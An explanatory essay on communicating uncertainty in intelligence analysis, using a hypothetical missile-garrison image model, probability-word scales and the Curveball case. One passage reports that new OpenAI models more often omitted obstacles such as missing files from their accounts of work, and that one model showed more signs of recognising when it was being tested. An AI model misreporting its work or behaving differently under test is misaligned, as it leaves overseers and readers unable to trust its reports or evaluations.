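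The commander may also hide real preparations. If concealment halves the detection rate to 45%, the chance that the launchers are preparing on a day without an alert rises from 0.2% to 1.2%. That is still low, but it is more than five times the figure Service B would be relying on if it took the lack of an alert as reassurance.

### Too few cases

Sparse input is data too scarce or patchy to estimate a probability precisely. Suppose Service A's 90% comes from 9 of 10 past moves, and its 5% from 5 of 100 hand-checked quiet days. Statisticians describe the uncertainty in such figures with a 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in at least 95% of repeated samples. The standard exact method gives an interval of 55.5% to 99.7% for 9 of 10, and 1.64% to 11.28% for 5 of 100.

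| | Detection rate | False-alert rate | Likelihood ratio | Chance an alert is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the worst end | 55.5% | 11.28% | 4.9 | 9% |
| As measured | 90% | 5% | 18 | 27% |
| Both at the best end | 99.7% | 1.64% | 61 | 55% |

Taking both rates at their extremes puts the 27% anywhere from about 9% to 55%, but two independent samples would seldom both skew the result that far in the same direction. A standard approximation that combines the two errors gives a narrower range of about 13% to 47%. Across that range an alert is more likely to be false than true, but the margin could be small or large.

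Most of this uncertainty comes from the false alerts, since Service A has seen only five. It can narrow the range by checking more quiet days, which are plentiful, instead of waiting years for more launchers to move. If it checked 1,000 quiet days and found 50 false alerts, the combined range would shrink to about 21% to 34%, even with only ten past moves.

The 2% base rate also has to be estimated from data. If it comes from 10 preparations in 500 days, its 95% interval runs from about 1% to 3.6%, which alone would put the 27% anywhere between about 15% and 40%. Service A can estimate the model's error rates better by checking more old images, but it can improve its estimate of the base rate only by watching for longer, and the garrison's habits may change in the meantime.

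A perfect record on a small sample is especially misleading. If the model raised no false alerts on 100 quiet days, a naive calculation would give an infinite likelihood ratio, which implies that every alert is real. Yet a model that raises false alerts on 3% of quiet days would raise none in 100 such days about one time in twenty. At a 3% rate, the likelihood ratio is 30, and the chance that an alert is real is only 38%.

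### Remedies and what they assume

An ensemble is a group of models that judge the same input, usually after training from different starting points or on different parts of the data. Their average is often better calibrated than any one of them, and disagreement among them suggests that the input is unusual. Ovadia and colleagues found that some methods of this kind performed surprisingly well when the data shifted. The benefit depends on the models making different mistakes. If five models each raised false alerts on 5% of quiet days, independently, all five would raise one on the same day on about 3 in 10 million quiet days. Five models trained on the same archive of launcher photographs will probably make many of the same mistakes, and a good decoy will fool all of them. The 1/s limit then applies to the ensemble as it does to a single model.

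Service A could instead run a separate check for unfamiliar inputs, using software that compares each new image with the training images and flags those that differ too much. This may catch images affected by snow or a failing camera. However, *Trust Issues* (2020) found that the usual method, which treats a model's own uncertainty as the warning sign, did not reliably detect unfamiliar patients in medical records. A good decoy poses a more basic problem, because its makers want it to look familiar.

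Physical limits provide a firmer check. A cargo ship cannot travel at 60 knots, whatever its transponder reports, so Raymaker and colleagues could detect a false report without having seen that kind of forgery before. In 22 busy ports with no reported spoofing, their method typically flagged fewer than 0.1% of vessels. But the count depends heavily on how strict the criteria are. At its monthly peak, the Canary Islands hotspot had 7 affected ships under their strict criteria and 403 under their loose ones.

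Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a list of answers that the evidence has not ruled out, and it guarantees how often the list will include the right one. Suppose the model scores every image for its resemblance to a launch preparation, and Service A has the scores from ten past moves. Service A keeps "preparing" on the list whenever today's score is at least as high as the lowest of those ten. If today is a real move like the others, its score is equally likely to fall in any of 11 places in the ranking, so the chance that it comes last is 1 in 11. The rule will therefore keep "preparing" on the list for at least 10 in 11 real moves, however badly calibrated the model's scores are. Service A can make a similar rule for "quiet". On some days both answers will stay on the list because the evidence does not rule out either one.

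This guarantee is attractive because it requires no theory of how the model works, but it does require enough cases. With ten past moves, Service A cannot guarantee a miss rate below 1 in 11. It needs 19 past moves to guarantee a rate of at most 5%, and 99 to guarantee at most 1%. Collecting 99 would take more than 13 years at the garrison's usual rate. *Pause and Reflect* found the same minimum for its own conformal method, and with fewer cases its system answered no questions.

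The guarantee also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* notes that a shift in the data voids it. If Service A had guaranteed that it would wrongly rule out "quiet" on no more than 5% of quiet days, the decoys would raise that rate to 9.25%. Even when the guarantee holds, it covers how often the list includes the truth. A partner could easily misread "95% guaranteed" as the chance that an alert is real, which is only 27%.

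None of these methods asks whether somebody is trying to fool the model. Analysts can put that question into the calculation by treating deception as a hypothesis with its own probability. They already do this with human sources, who may lie, as the Iraqi defector known as Curveball did. At the garrison it means dividing quiet days into those with decoys and those without:

| Hypothesis | Before the alert | Chance of an alert | After the alert |
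|---|---|---|---|
| Launchers preparing | 2% | 90% | 17% |
| Decoys on display | 4.9% | 90% | 41% |
| Ordinary quiet day | 93.1% | 5% | 43% |

After an alert, decoys are more than twice as likely as real preparations. Service A can also use the table to decide what to look for next, which is evidence that would differ between the top two rows. Suppose it hears a certain kind of radio traffic on 80% of days with real preparations and on 20% of all other days. If it hears that traffic on the morning of the alert, the probability of real preparations rises from 17% to 44%. If the commander has faked the radio traffic as well, the probability rises less or not at all.

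Raymaker and colleagues worked through rival explanations in much the same way, though without assigning probabilities. Each explanation predicted something they could check. Solar storms shift GPS positions by tens of metres, far less than their 5 km threshold. Jamming leaves gaps in a ship's track instead of creating a coherent false track. A faulty receiver affects only one ship. Crews sometimes falsify their own positions, but the typical hotspot involved ships from 30 flag states, and it is hard to see why so many unconnected crews would falsify their positions in the same place at the same time.

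The 5% figure for decoys is the weak point of the deception hypothesis, because nobody can count the decoys that succeeded, and some will be in Service A's records as real preparations. An analyst who wants to dismiss an alert can also choose a high figure. Writing it down at least lets colleagues see the choice and ask for evidence. To lower the probability behind an alert to 5%, for example, the analyst would have to claim that decoys are out on about 35% of quiet days.

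Sometimes it is best for the model to abstain, meaning it gives no estimate, because the input is too poor, for example when cloud covers half the garrison. This avoids a false 27%, but the abstention itself may be informative. A commander who prefers to move under cloud will make the model abstain more often on days with real preparations. If it abstains on 50% of those days and 20% of quiet days, an abstention has a likelihood ratio of 2.5 and raises the probability of preparations from 2% to about 5%. If the system sent nothing when the model abstained, Service B would be left to assume that all was quiet.

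Abstention also depends on the model reporting that something was missing. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the company's new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. The tests did not involve intelligence reports, where the same failure would be serious. If a model could not open half of the week's images, it might draft a fluent assessment from the rest without saying so, and readers would assume it had seen them all.

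A model's calibration in a test may also differ from its calibration in real use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. Nobody has shown that this changes the confidence it states, but if it did, choosing different test questions could not easily fix the problem. Service A can at least check for missing files by using ordinary software to record which images the model opened and compare them with the list it was supposed to use, rather than relying on the model's own account.

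## How national standards put likelihood and confidence into words

Service A's analysts have a figure of 27% for the alert at the missile garrison, but they will probably report it to Service B in words. American, British and NATO standards all express likelihood mainly in phrases such as "unlikely" and attach a range of percentages to each phrase, but the ranges differ between standards. A second set of words, usually "high", "moderate" or "low", describes the analytic confidence behind the judgement, and services also disagree about what those words mean.

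### Kent's "serious possibility"

In March 1951 a US intelligence estimate described an attack on Yugoslavia that year as a "serious possibility". A few days later a senior State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who sat on the board responsible for the estimate, what odds the phrase stood for. In his 1964 article *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls answering 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had agreed to the wording, what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

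Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to fix the meaning of such phrases. They began with eleven grades of probability but settled on five, because the evidence rarely justified such fine distinctions and no phrase could convey them. "Almost certain" meant 93%, give or take 6 points, and "probable" meant 75%, give or take 12. "Chances about even" meant 50% and "probably not" meant 30%, each give or take 10. "Almost certainly not" meant 7%, give or take 5. They reserved "possible" for things that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody could estimate, and they ruled out "serious possibility" and any other phrase that strengthened the word.

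The garrison's 27% falls under "probably not", for which Kent accepted "unlikely" and "improbable" as synonyms. In a footnote, he noted that a 30% chance of something important is highly significant, yet a reader who sees "improbable" will probably take a much more negative view than the writer intended. He thought writers could avoid this only by using more words. After the alert, real preparations are more than ten times as likely as on an ordinary day, but a minister who reads "unlikely" may still disregard the warning.

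Some of Kent's colleagues, whom he called "poets", thought his table gave language a bogus precision. He conceded their point that many readers are poets too and will miss a careful writer's exact meaning. Those who wanted definitions had also produced conflicting ones. Photo-interpreters used "possible" roughly where Kent used "probable", and "probable" where he used "almost certain". An analyst who copied a photo-interpreter's "probable" into an estimate could therefore turn a judgement of about 93% into one of about 75%.

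*The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a companion article by Wark, reported a survey that found general agreement on "probable" and much disagreement on other expressions. Kent's table never became official. In a later note introducing Kent's article, the CIA's editors wrote that his efforts to quantify judgements "did not prevail".

### The reforms after Iraq

A 2019 National Intelligence University paper, released by ODNI in 2024, traces the separate history of confidence levels. In the 1950s American analysts used "confidence" mostly for the margin of error around a number, such as Soviet industrial output. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with percentages for the probability of a judgement and letters for confidence in the sources, then dropped the scheme. By the early 2000s national estimates often stated confidence levels without defining them, as the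 flawed October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes did.

In 2004 Congress required reviewers to check whether intelligence products properly expressed uncertainty. A 2007 directive, known as ICD 203, told analysts to state their level of confidence but did not define the levels. Senior readers complained about sentences that mixed confidence with likelihood. The current version of the directive, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence and requires them to take their likelihood terms from a fixed scale.

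Dhami (2018), in *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis*, dates the first standard scales of both the US National Intelligence Council and Britain's Defence Intelligence to the mid-2000s, and attributes the renewed interest in communicating uncertainty partly to Iraq. Dhami notes that neither body based its scale on research into how people use the words. The current British scale is the Probability Yardstick, set out in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). According to that guidance, academic research informed its terms and ranges.

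### Three scales side by side

The table shows the American, British and NATO scales. The NATO figures come from a ratification draft of *Allied Joint Doctrine for Intelligence Procedures*, so later editions may differ. Each column runs from least to most likely, and terms in the same row match only roughly.

| United States | United Kingdom | NATO draft |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0% to 5% | Highly unlikely: below 10% |
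| Very unlikely, highly improbable: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: 10–20% | Unlikely: 10–40% |
| Unlikely, improbable: 20–45% | Unlikely: 25–35% | |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: 40% to below 50% | Even chance: 40–60% |
| Likely, probable: 55–80% | Likely, probable: 55–75% | Likely: 60–90% |
| Very likely, highly probable: 80–95% | Highly likely: 80–90% | |
| Almost certain, nearly certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: 95% to below 100% | Highly likely: above 90% |

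Neighbouring American ranges share an endpoint, so an analyst can call 20% either "very unlikely" or "unlikely". The British ranges are separated by six gaps of five percentage points each, which leave 30% of the scale without a term, including exactly 50%. The UK government marks most of the limits as approximate, so analysts presumably round a figure that falls in a gap to the nearest range, but two analysts with the same figure may round in different directions.

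The worst clash is between British and NATO usage, which give the same two phrases ranges that do not overlap. "Highly likely" means 80% to 90% in British usage and more than 90% in the NATO draft. "Highly unlikely" means 10% to 20% in British usage and less than 10% in the NATO draft.

The meanings of these terms also change over time within one country. In the Defence Intelligence scale that Dhami examined, "realistic possibility" covered 25% to 50%, but it now begins at 40%. Defence Intelligence would once have called the garrison's 27% a realistic possibility, while a British analyst today would call it unlikely. Anyone comparing an old report with a new one could mistake the change in wording for a fall in the threat.

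### Converting between the scales

The next table converts ten probabilities, several of which come from the garrison.

| Probability | United States | United Kingdom | NATO draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (ordinary day) | Almost no chance | Remote chance | Highly unlikely |
| 17% (alert, with decoys) | Very unlikely | Highly unlikely | Unlikely |
| 22% | Unlikely | No term | Unlikely |
| 27% (alert) | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
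| 42% | Unlikely | Realistic possibility | Even chance |
| 50% | Roughly even chance | No term | Even chance |
| 67% (alert in a crisis) | Likely | Likely | Likely |
| 78% | Likely | No term | Likely |
| 85% | Very likely | Highly likely | Likely |
| 92% | Very likely | No term | Highly likely |

A likelihood of 42% gives a different impression on each of the three scales. A British reader who applies the British scale to the American "unlikely" will think of 25% to 35%, at least seven points too low. At 78%, the American term is "likely", which suggests 55% to 75% to a British reader. If a British analyst converted the number instead of the word, they would round 78% to 80% and call it "highly likely". A NATO reader could then take that as more than 90%, at least 12 points above the original estimate, without any new evidence.

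Converting the number is still safer than copying the word, if the number is available. Without it, the word often has no single equivalent in the other country's standard. The American "unlikely" covers 20% to 45%, which includes all of the British "unlikely", the top of "highly unlikely" and the lower half of "realistic possibility".

Even when both services use the same scale, a word conveys only a range of probabilities. Suppose Service A reports the alert only as "unlikely". Service B knows that Service A assumed a base rate of 2%, but believes that during a crisis the launchers prepare on 10% of days. To update the assessment, Service B has to divide the posterior odds by Service A's prior odds to recover the likelihood ratio, and then apply its own base rate.

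| What Service B receives | Probability recovered | Likelihood ratio | Probability at a 10% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The figure 27% | 27% | 18 | 67% |
| "Unlikely", UK scale | 25–35% | 16–26 | 64–75% |
| "Unlikely", US scale | 20–45% | 12–40 | 58–82% |
| "Unlikely", NATO draft | 10–40% | 5–33 | 38–78% |

Service B can still conclude from the British or American word that real preparations are more likely than not, but it cannot do so from the NATO word, because that word's range starts well below 50%.

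Words lose the most information about rare events. At the garrison, the chance of real preparations is 2% on an ordinary day and 0.2% on a day without an alert. If the commander hides half of his preparations from the model, the chance on a day without an alert is 1.2%, six times higher. On the British scale, all three are a "remote chance", so the wording would not show the increase. The American scale starts at 1%, so it has no term for 0.2%.

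Combining probability words makes the ranges wider still. If American analysts write that a missile unit is likely to deploy, and that if it deploys it is likely to fire, the chance that it does both is between 30% (0.55 × 0.55) and 64% (0.80 × 0.80), which runs from "unlikely" to "likely". *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers* reports four experiments, with 213, 201, 26 and 343 participants, in which people averaged and multiplied sets of four probabilities. Both intelligence analysts and other participants were more accurate with numbers than with words.

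### Grading sources and information

NATO also has a code for grading individual pieces of information before anyone writes an assessment. A letter rates the source or sensor and a number rates the information.

| Number | What it says of the information | Letter | What it says of the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Completely credible | A | Completely reliable |
| 2 | Probably true | B | Usually reliable |
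| 3 | Possibly true | C | Fairly reliable |
| 4 | Doubtful | D | Not usually reliable |
| 5 | Improbable | E | Unreliable |
| 6 | No judgement possible | F | No judgement possible |

An item graded B2 comes from a usually reliable source and is probably true. NATO tells evaluators to judge the source's reliability and the item's credibility separately, so that a reliable source does not make a doubtful claim look better. When the source is a sensor, the grade should draw on what the evaluator knows about its accuracy.

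The garrison model shows why the separation matters. It is right on 949 days in 1,000, which seems to deserve a B. But an alert from it has only a 27% chance of being real, so the alert is closer to "doubtful", and B4 would be a fair grade. The absence of an alert deserves B1, because the garrison is quiet on 99.8% of days without one. An evaluator who let the model's overall accuracy influence the alert's grade would write B2 and tell the reader that the launchers are probably preparing.

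The scale has no percentages, so another evaluator could reasonably grade the alert B3 or B5. Kent objected that an earlier version of the code put "possibly true" in the middle of a scale of odds. In that version, a 1 meant that other sources had confirmed the information, but NATO's draft defines a 1 as "completely credible", which does not necessarily mean that another source has confirmed it.

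F and 6 mean that the evaluator does not know. A new model with no test record should get an F, but because F comes after E, a hurried reader may mistake it for the worst grade.

### What "moderate confidence" means

British analysts combine three criteria to rate their confidence in a judgement as high, moderate or low. The criteria are the information base, meaning the sources behind the judgement; analytical rigour, meaning how analysts examined the information; and complexity and volatility, which includes how quickly the situation is changing. Analysts also write a short statement explaining where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, how they could reduce it.

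For the garrison, the criteria could support different levels of confidence. Ten years of clear images would be a strong information base, but the analysis would be weak if nobody had considered decoys, and the situation would be volatile in a crisis. The overall rating might be "moderate", but a stable garrison with poor images and careful analysis might get the same rating. Service B would respond differently to the two cases, and it could distinguish them only by reading the accompanying statement.

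In NATO's draft, high confidence means that good information from several collection capabilities allows a clear judgement. An alert from a single model cannot meet that definition, however long the model's test record. Moderate confidence covers evidence that is credible but uncorroborated, or evidence that is open to several interpretations. Low confidence means that the information is fragmentary or the sources are of doubtful reliability.

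American agencies could not agree on a definition of the confidence levels. According to the National Intelligence University paper, most used the same three levels but assigned them by different criteria. All gave the most weight to source quality. Some also considered how many assumptions the analysts had made, how hard the question was, or whether an adversary might be deceiving them. For the garrison, an agency that considered deception might give an alert low confidence, while one that looked only at image quality might give it high confidence. The paper also describes "moderate" as the apparent default for most products, and a rating that hardly varies gives the reader little information. The directive as later amended still does not define the levels.

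The paper uses two invented countries to show how likelihood and confidence are related. An analyst can sensibly judge that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow and have moderate confidence in that judgement. The paper calls it nonsensical to judge that Sylvania will almost certainly invade and have low confidence in that judgement, since poor evidence can't justify near certainty.

This reasoning depends on the base rate, which the paper's example leaves out. Most countries do not invade a neighbour on any given day, so an analyst with almost no information about Sylvania could still say, from the base rate alone, that it will almost certainly not invade tomorrow. The same is true at the garrison, where launchers stay put on 98% of days. In these cases, low confidence means that new evidence could change the estimate a great deal, not that the probability should be near 50%.

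The paper offers four options. US agencies could reinforce confidence levels by agreeing on clear criteria and testing them before adoption. They could refine the concept, on the grounds that analysts borrowed it from statistics without the calculations that made it rigorous. They could replace it with another way to measure and convey uncertainty, or they could do nothing. The authors doubt that better guidance would be enough, because they suspect that the concept is at fault, and they invite readers to vote. They also think the question is worth revisiting because AI and advanced analytics might calculate uncertainty directly.

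### How people read the words

Official scales help only if analysts and readers use them. Dhami showed 26 analysts from one British intelligence organisation pictures of 11 spinners, with between 0% and 100% of each shaded black, and asked them to describe in words the chance that a pointer would land on black. The analysts used 145 distinct phrases in total. They used "likely" for chances of 60% to 80%, "unlikely" for 10% to 40% and "possible" for 10% to 60%. None used "realistic possibility", although it was an official British term covering a quarter of the scale. One Canadian intelligence unit had already banned the phrase because "realistic" adds a second expression of probability to "possibility".

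Dhami also describes a study in which Wallsten and colleagues gave 119 CIA analysts a similar task and collected 170 phrases. Each analyst was fairly consistent, but the analysts differed from one another. A service that always heard from the same analyst could learn what that person meant by "likely", but a partner abroad usually doesn't know who wrote the report.

In another study, by Ho and colleagues, 61 Canadian and British analysts rated how well different percentages could stand in for phrases from the American and British scales. They put the phrases in roughly the official order but gave them different numerical values. Mandel found that analysts and students read the same phrase as a higher probability when it described a military operation failing than when it described one succeeding. Readers may therefore take "unlikely" more seriously in a warning than in good news, which would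 partly offset the effect that worried Kent. Kucharski, in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, also found wide differences in how people interpreted such phrases in a large public quiz.

Mandel and Irwin (2023), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, review experiments in which readers came closer to the intended meaning of a probability term when the sentence itself gave the numerical range, as in "very likely [90% chance or greater]", than when they had a separate table. Researchers replicated the result in 24 countries and 17 languages, and later found it for the American intelligence scale too.

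Duke (2023), in *Probability and confidence*, ran several experiments on how people interpret American intelligence language, including two with 275 and 796 participants. Adding numerical ranges improved participants' understanding of the likelihood phrases but not of the confidence levels. Participants did not grasp that lower confidence should mean a less precise estimate. For the garrison, Service A could state the precision directly, as a range of about 13% to 47% if it has checked 100 quiet days or about 21% to 34% if it has checked 1,000. Readers can compare these ranges without knowing what "moderate" means.

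For *Uncertainty handling in estimative intelligence*, Isaksen and McNaught interviewed ten senior Norwegian military decision-makers, mostly generals and admirals, and eight intelligence analysts. Most of the decision-makers preferred to receive likelihoods in words rather than numbers. They also found confidence ratings opaque, and several thought that analysts preferred reporting facts to making predictions.

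Both groups agreed that decision-makers need to know whether collecting more intelligence could change the decision. They can learn this at least partly from Service A's two ranges, but not from a confidence level alone. If Service B would act at 10% and the whole range is above that, it gains nothing by waiting for Service A to check more quiet days. If Service B would act only at 40%, the check may determine whether it should act, because the top of the range could fall below 40%.

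### How language models read and use them

Language models now also read these expressions, and sometimes write them. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models ten times what probability each of 11 expressions conveys. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do, and nearly all agreed on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They gave most other expressions higher probabilities than people did. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among the models and 37% among people.

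If a model uses "unlikely" for a higher probability than its reader takes the word to mean, the reader will underestimate the threat. There was weak evidence that this difference is, on average, about two percentage points larger for negative expressions such as "unlikely" than for positive ones such as "likely". Most warnings concern events with a probability below 50%, so analysts need negative expressions most often.

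People are also less consistent than the models in how they interpret "likely" and "unlikely". If the two words were exact opposites, the probabilities assigned to them would add up to 100%. The human averages add up to 85%, and the models' averages to about 96%. A human reader may therefore draw different conclusions from "the launchers are unlikely to move" and "the launchers are likely to stay", even though the sentences mean the same thing.

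Petridis and colleagues also tested each model's consistency by asking it to turn a number into a word and then, separately, to turn that word back into a number. Always answering 50 would give an average error of 25 points. GPT-5.5 was off by 4.5 points and Claude Opus 4.5 by 6.6, but Claude Haiku 4.5 was off by 15 and the small model Llama 3 8B by nearly 28. An error of 5 points would leave the garrison's 27% within the American range for "unlikely", while an error of 15 could turn it into 12% or 42%. Each model read only the words it had written itself. Two allied services would probably use different models, and the experiment did not measure how much a number changes when one model writes the word and another reads it.

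How a model interprets a likelihood phrase may also depend on whether it already rates the statement as true. Petridis and colleagues cite work by Belem and colleagues in which language models assigned a higher probability to the same phrase when they rated the statement it described as true. People do this too, but much less. If Service B uses a model to turn an ally's report into numbers, the result may partly reflect the model's estimate of the threat instead of the ally's.

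Knowing what a word means is different from using it correctly. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compiled human ratings of 115 expressions of uncertainty. They then used models' answers to quiz questions to calculate which probability for each expression best predicted whether an answer was right.

| Expression | What people take it to mean | Fitted to GPT-4o's answers |
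|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 92% | 68% |
| Very likely | 85% | 36% |
| I think | 63% | 71% |
| Likely | 66% | 0% |

GPT-4o was more often right when it said "I think" than when it said "very likely". The figures come from one old model on one set of science questions, and the 0% for "likely" probably reflects a handful of cases. But they show an error that the word-to-number test cannot detect, since a model could define "very likely" as 85% and still use it for claims that are right only a third of the time.

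Duan and colleagues found that a table fitted to a model's own answers predicted its errors better than the human table did. On one set of mathematics problems, the human table did worse than chance for GPT-4o, with an AUC of 0.41, and the fitted table raised this to about 0.6. Tables fitted to one model also worked reasonably well for others, though not equally well. Service A could therefore use a fitted table to estimate how likely its model is to be right when it uses a given phrase. To fit the table, it would need assessments on the same subject whose outcomes are known, since a table fitted to science questions may not apply to missile garrisons.

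### Numbers or words

The UK government prefers words because most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and readers might take a figure such as 55% as more precise than it is. This concern is reasonable for a judgement about, say, a foreign leader's intentions. Dhami cites a study of Canadian analysts who shared it, found it hard to calculate probabilities for such questions, and worried that managers would use the numbers to assess them. The possibility of such assessment is a reason for a receiving service to favour numbers, because it needs some way to check its partner's record.

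The British reason does not apply to the garrison model, because its 27% comes from counts of alerts, real preparations and quiet days. Replacing that figure with "unlikely" discards information that Service A has and Service B could use.

A model's figure can also be falsely precise. A bare "27%" looks much more certain than it is when it rests on only ten past moves. The word "unlikely" is no better at conveying this, because its American range is 20% to 45% whether Service A has studied ten moves or a thousand. That range is narrower than the 13% to 47% that the small sample supports and wider than the 21% to 34% that the larger sample of quiet days would allow. Neither the word nor the range accounts for decoys, which would lower the probability to 17%.

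Figures from language models need more caution. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) distinguishes a probability that a model writes as text from one that software calculates from the model's token probabilities. A report could show either as "27%", but neither is based on a count of past events. The British objection applies to both kinds of figure until someone has compared enough of them with actual outcomes. Using words instead would not solve the problem, because GPT-4o's "very likely" was no more trustworthy than an untested percentage.

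Reports for decision-makers who prefer words can include numbers too. Service A could write "unlikely (27%, range 13% to 47%)", which would show readers that the evidence fits three American terms, from "very unlikely" to "roughly even chance".

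## How doubt is lost as a report passes between services

Service A can write "unlikely (27%, range 13% to 47%)", but the next summary may leave out the figures in brackets. When people or systems drop a doubtful claim's caveats or origin as they pass it on, the claim can come to look well founded. This is called confidence laundering, which is a descriptive label and not an official term. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it for handoffs between AI programs.

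Confidence laundering can happen without any intent to deceive. The nearest official description comes from the WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush appointed to investigate American intelligence on Iraq's weapons. Its *List of Findings and Recommendations* criticises "layering", in which analysts base a broad assessment on an earlier one without carrying over the earlier one's uncertainties.

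### Five changes to one alert

Suppose Service A tells Service B: "The launchers are unlikely (27%, range 13% to 47%) to be preparing to move. This rests on one alert from an image model, and we have not ruled out decoys." With Service A's permission, Service B passes a version to another ally, Service C.

| What happens | What the next reader sees | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| An analyst at Service B shortens the report | "There is a 27% chance that the launchers are preparing to move, based on one alert from an image model." | The range and the warning about decoys |
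| A security officer disguises the source | "There is a 27% chance that the launchers are preparing to move, according to a sensitive technical source." | That a model raised the alert, and that there was only one |
| An editor rounds the figure up | "There is a one-in-three chance that the launchers are preparing to move, according to a sensitive technical source." | Six percentage points of doubt |
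| Service B relays the claim to Service C | "Service B reports a one-in-three chance that the launchers are preparing to move." | Service A's part in it |
| Service A discovers decoys and withdraws its report | The same sentence, still in Service C's files | The withdrawal, which reached only Service B |

Most of these changes are easy to defend. Ministers want short reports, and rules on protecting sources may require the vaguer description. But Service C will now judge the claim by the reputation of Service B, which has never seen the images.

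The missing warning about decoys does more damage than the rounding. Suppose Service C knows that Service A assumed a base rate of 2%, and replaces it with its own crisis estimate of 10%. Service C would get 67% from the original 27%, and 73% from the rounded figure. If decoys are deployed on 5% of quiet days, the right answer is about 52%.

### Curveball: from German interviews to American reports

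The best-documented case is Curveball, the Iraqi defector whose invented story helped justify the 2003 Iraq War. *Case Study* (WMD Commission, 2005) traces the story through the American agencies but does not name the foreign service that handled him. A declassified CIA memo, *CIA Contact with BND Source "Curveball"*, identifies that service as the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service.

Curveball was a chemical engineer who arrived in Munich in November 1999 and applied for asylum. He told the BND that he had helped to build germ-weapon factories on trucks, which international inspectors would struggle to find. The BND questioned him from January 2000 to September 2001. Five senior BND officials later told the Los Angeles Times, for *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*, that his information was mostly second-hand and impossible to confirm. By their account, he had visited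 only one of the sites he named, had never claimed to have made a biological agent, and had heard only rumours of a fatal accident that American officials later said he had witnessed.

These interviews were held in Arabic and English, and the BND passed German summaries of them to a US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) team in Munich. The team translated the summaries into English and summarised them again. The BND would not let Americans question Curveball, claiming that he spoke no English and hated Americans. According to *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007), it later refused to give the CIA the original transcripts.

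The German officials insist they told the Americans that they could not verify the story, though they had an obvious interest in saying so after the war. Robin Butler, who led the British inquiry into prewar intelligence, told the Los Angeles Times that incomplete German reporting led Britain to assume the trucks could make weapons-grade agents such as anthrax spores. Curveball had described only a liquid slurry, which was unsuitable for bombs or warheads. So whatever the BND said about verification, some important detail was lost when it first passed the reports on.

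The DIA's human-intelligence branch sent almost 100 of Curveball's reports to other American agencies. It knew it had no access to him, yet it did not try to check who he was or whether he could have seen what he described. An official there told the Commission that the branch was just a "conduit" and that a source counted as validated if analysts believed his information. Analysts can judge whether a story is consistent and technically possible, but that does not establish that the source was there. Readers who received so many official reports could easily assume that somebody had checked the source.

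### From the CIA to the October 2002 estimate

The CIA's weapons analysts believed Curveball because his account was detailed, technically feasible and close to what they already suspected. The operations directorate, which runs human sources, was getting less reassuring reports about him. An American who met him for a medical test in May 2000 noticed that he spoke excellent English and appeared to be hungover. By early 2001 the BND was describing him as "out of control" and could not find him.

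In April 2002 another foreign service, which the Los Angeles Times identifies as Britain's MI6, told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. The same message said the service was inclined to believe much of his reporting. The CIA's weapons analysts knew about these concerns, but the agency did not share the operational messages with analysts elsewhere.

Official statements about Iraq's biological weapons meanwhile became more certain:

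| Date | Where it appeared | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | National intelligence estimate | Iraq is "probably continuing work" on biological agents |
| December 2000 | Special intelligence report | "Credible reporting from a single source suggests" production, but "we cannot confirm" it |
| October 2001 | CIA weapons centre report | Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents |
| September 2002 | CIA director's testimony to Congress | "We know" that Iraq has developed mobile production |
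| October 2002 | National intelligence estimate | Iraq "has" biological weapons, with "high confidence" |

The BND's interviews had ended by September 2001, so the two statements from 2002 rested on nothing new from Curveball.

The October 2002 estimate, the agencies' joint judgement on Iraq's weapons, attributed its account of the mobile factories to multiple sources, but Curveball had supplied about 100 reports and the others one each. The estimate also called him "credible". The Commission thought this meant only that his designs could work, but a lay reader would take it as a judgement of the man. The estimate did not mention that American intelligence had never had direct access to him to test his story, or that his handlers found him difficult.

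The estimate was also long, which encouraged policymakers to rely on the key judgements at the front, which had fewer caveats. One CIA analyst told the Commission that much of the agencies' confidence about chemical weapons, a subject on which Curveball claimed no inside knowledge, rested on their confidence about biological ones. This is a clear example of layering, because the conclusions other analysts drew from Curveball's story did not include the doubts about him.

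### The warnings before the United Nations speech

On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, presented the case against Iraq to the United Nations Security Council. He cited an eyewitness to the mobile factories who, he said, had been present when an accident killed 12 technicians. Nobody had told him that CIA officers doubted this witness.

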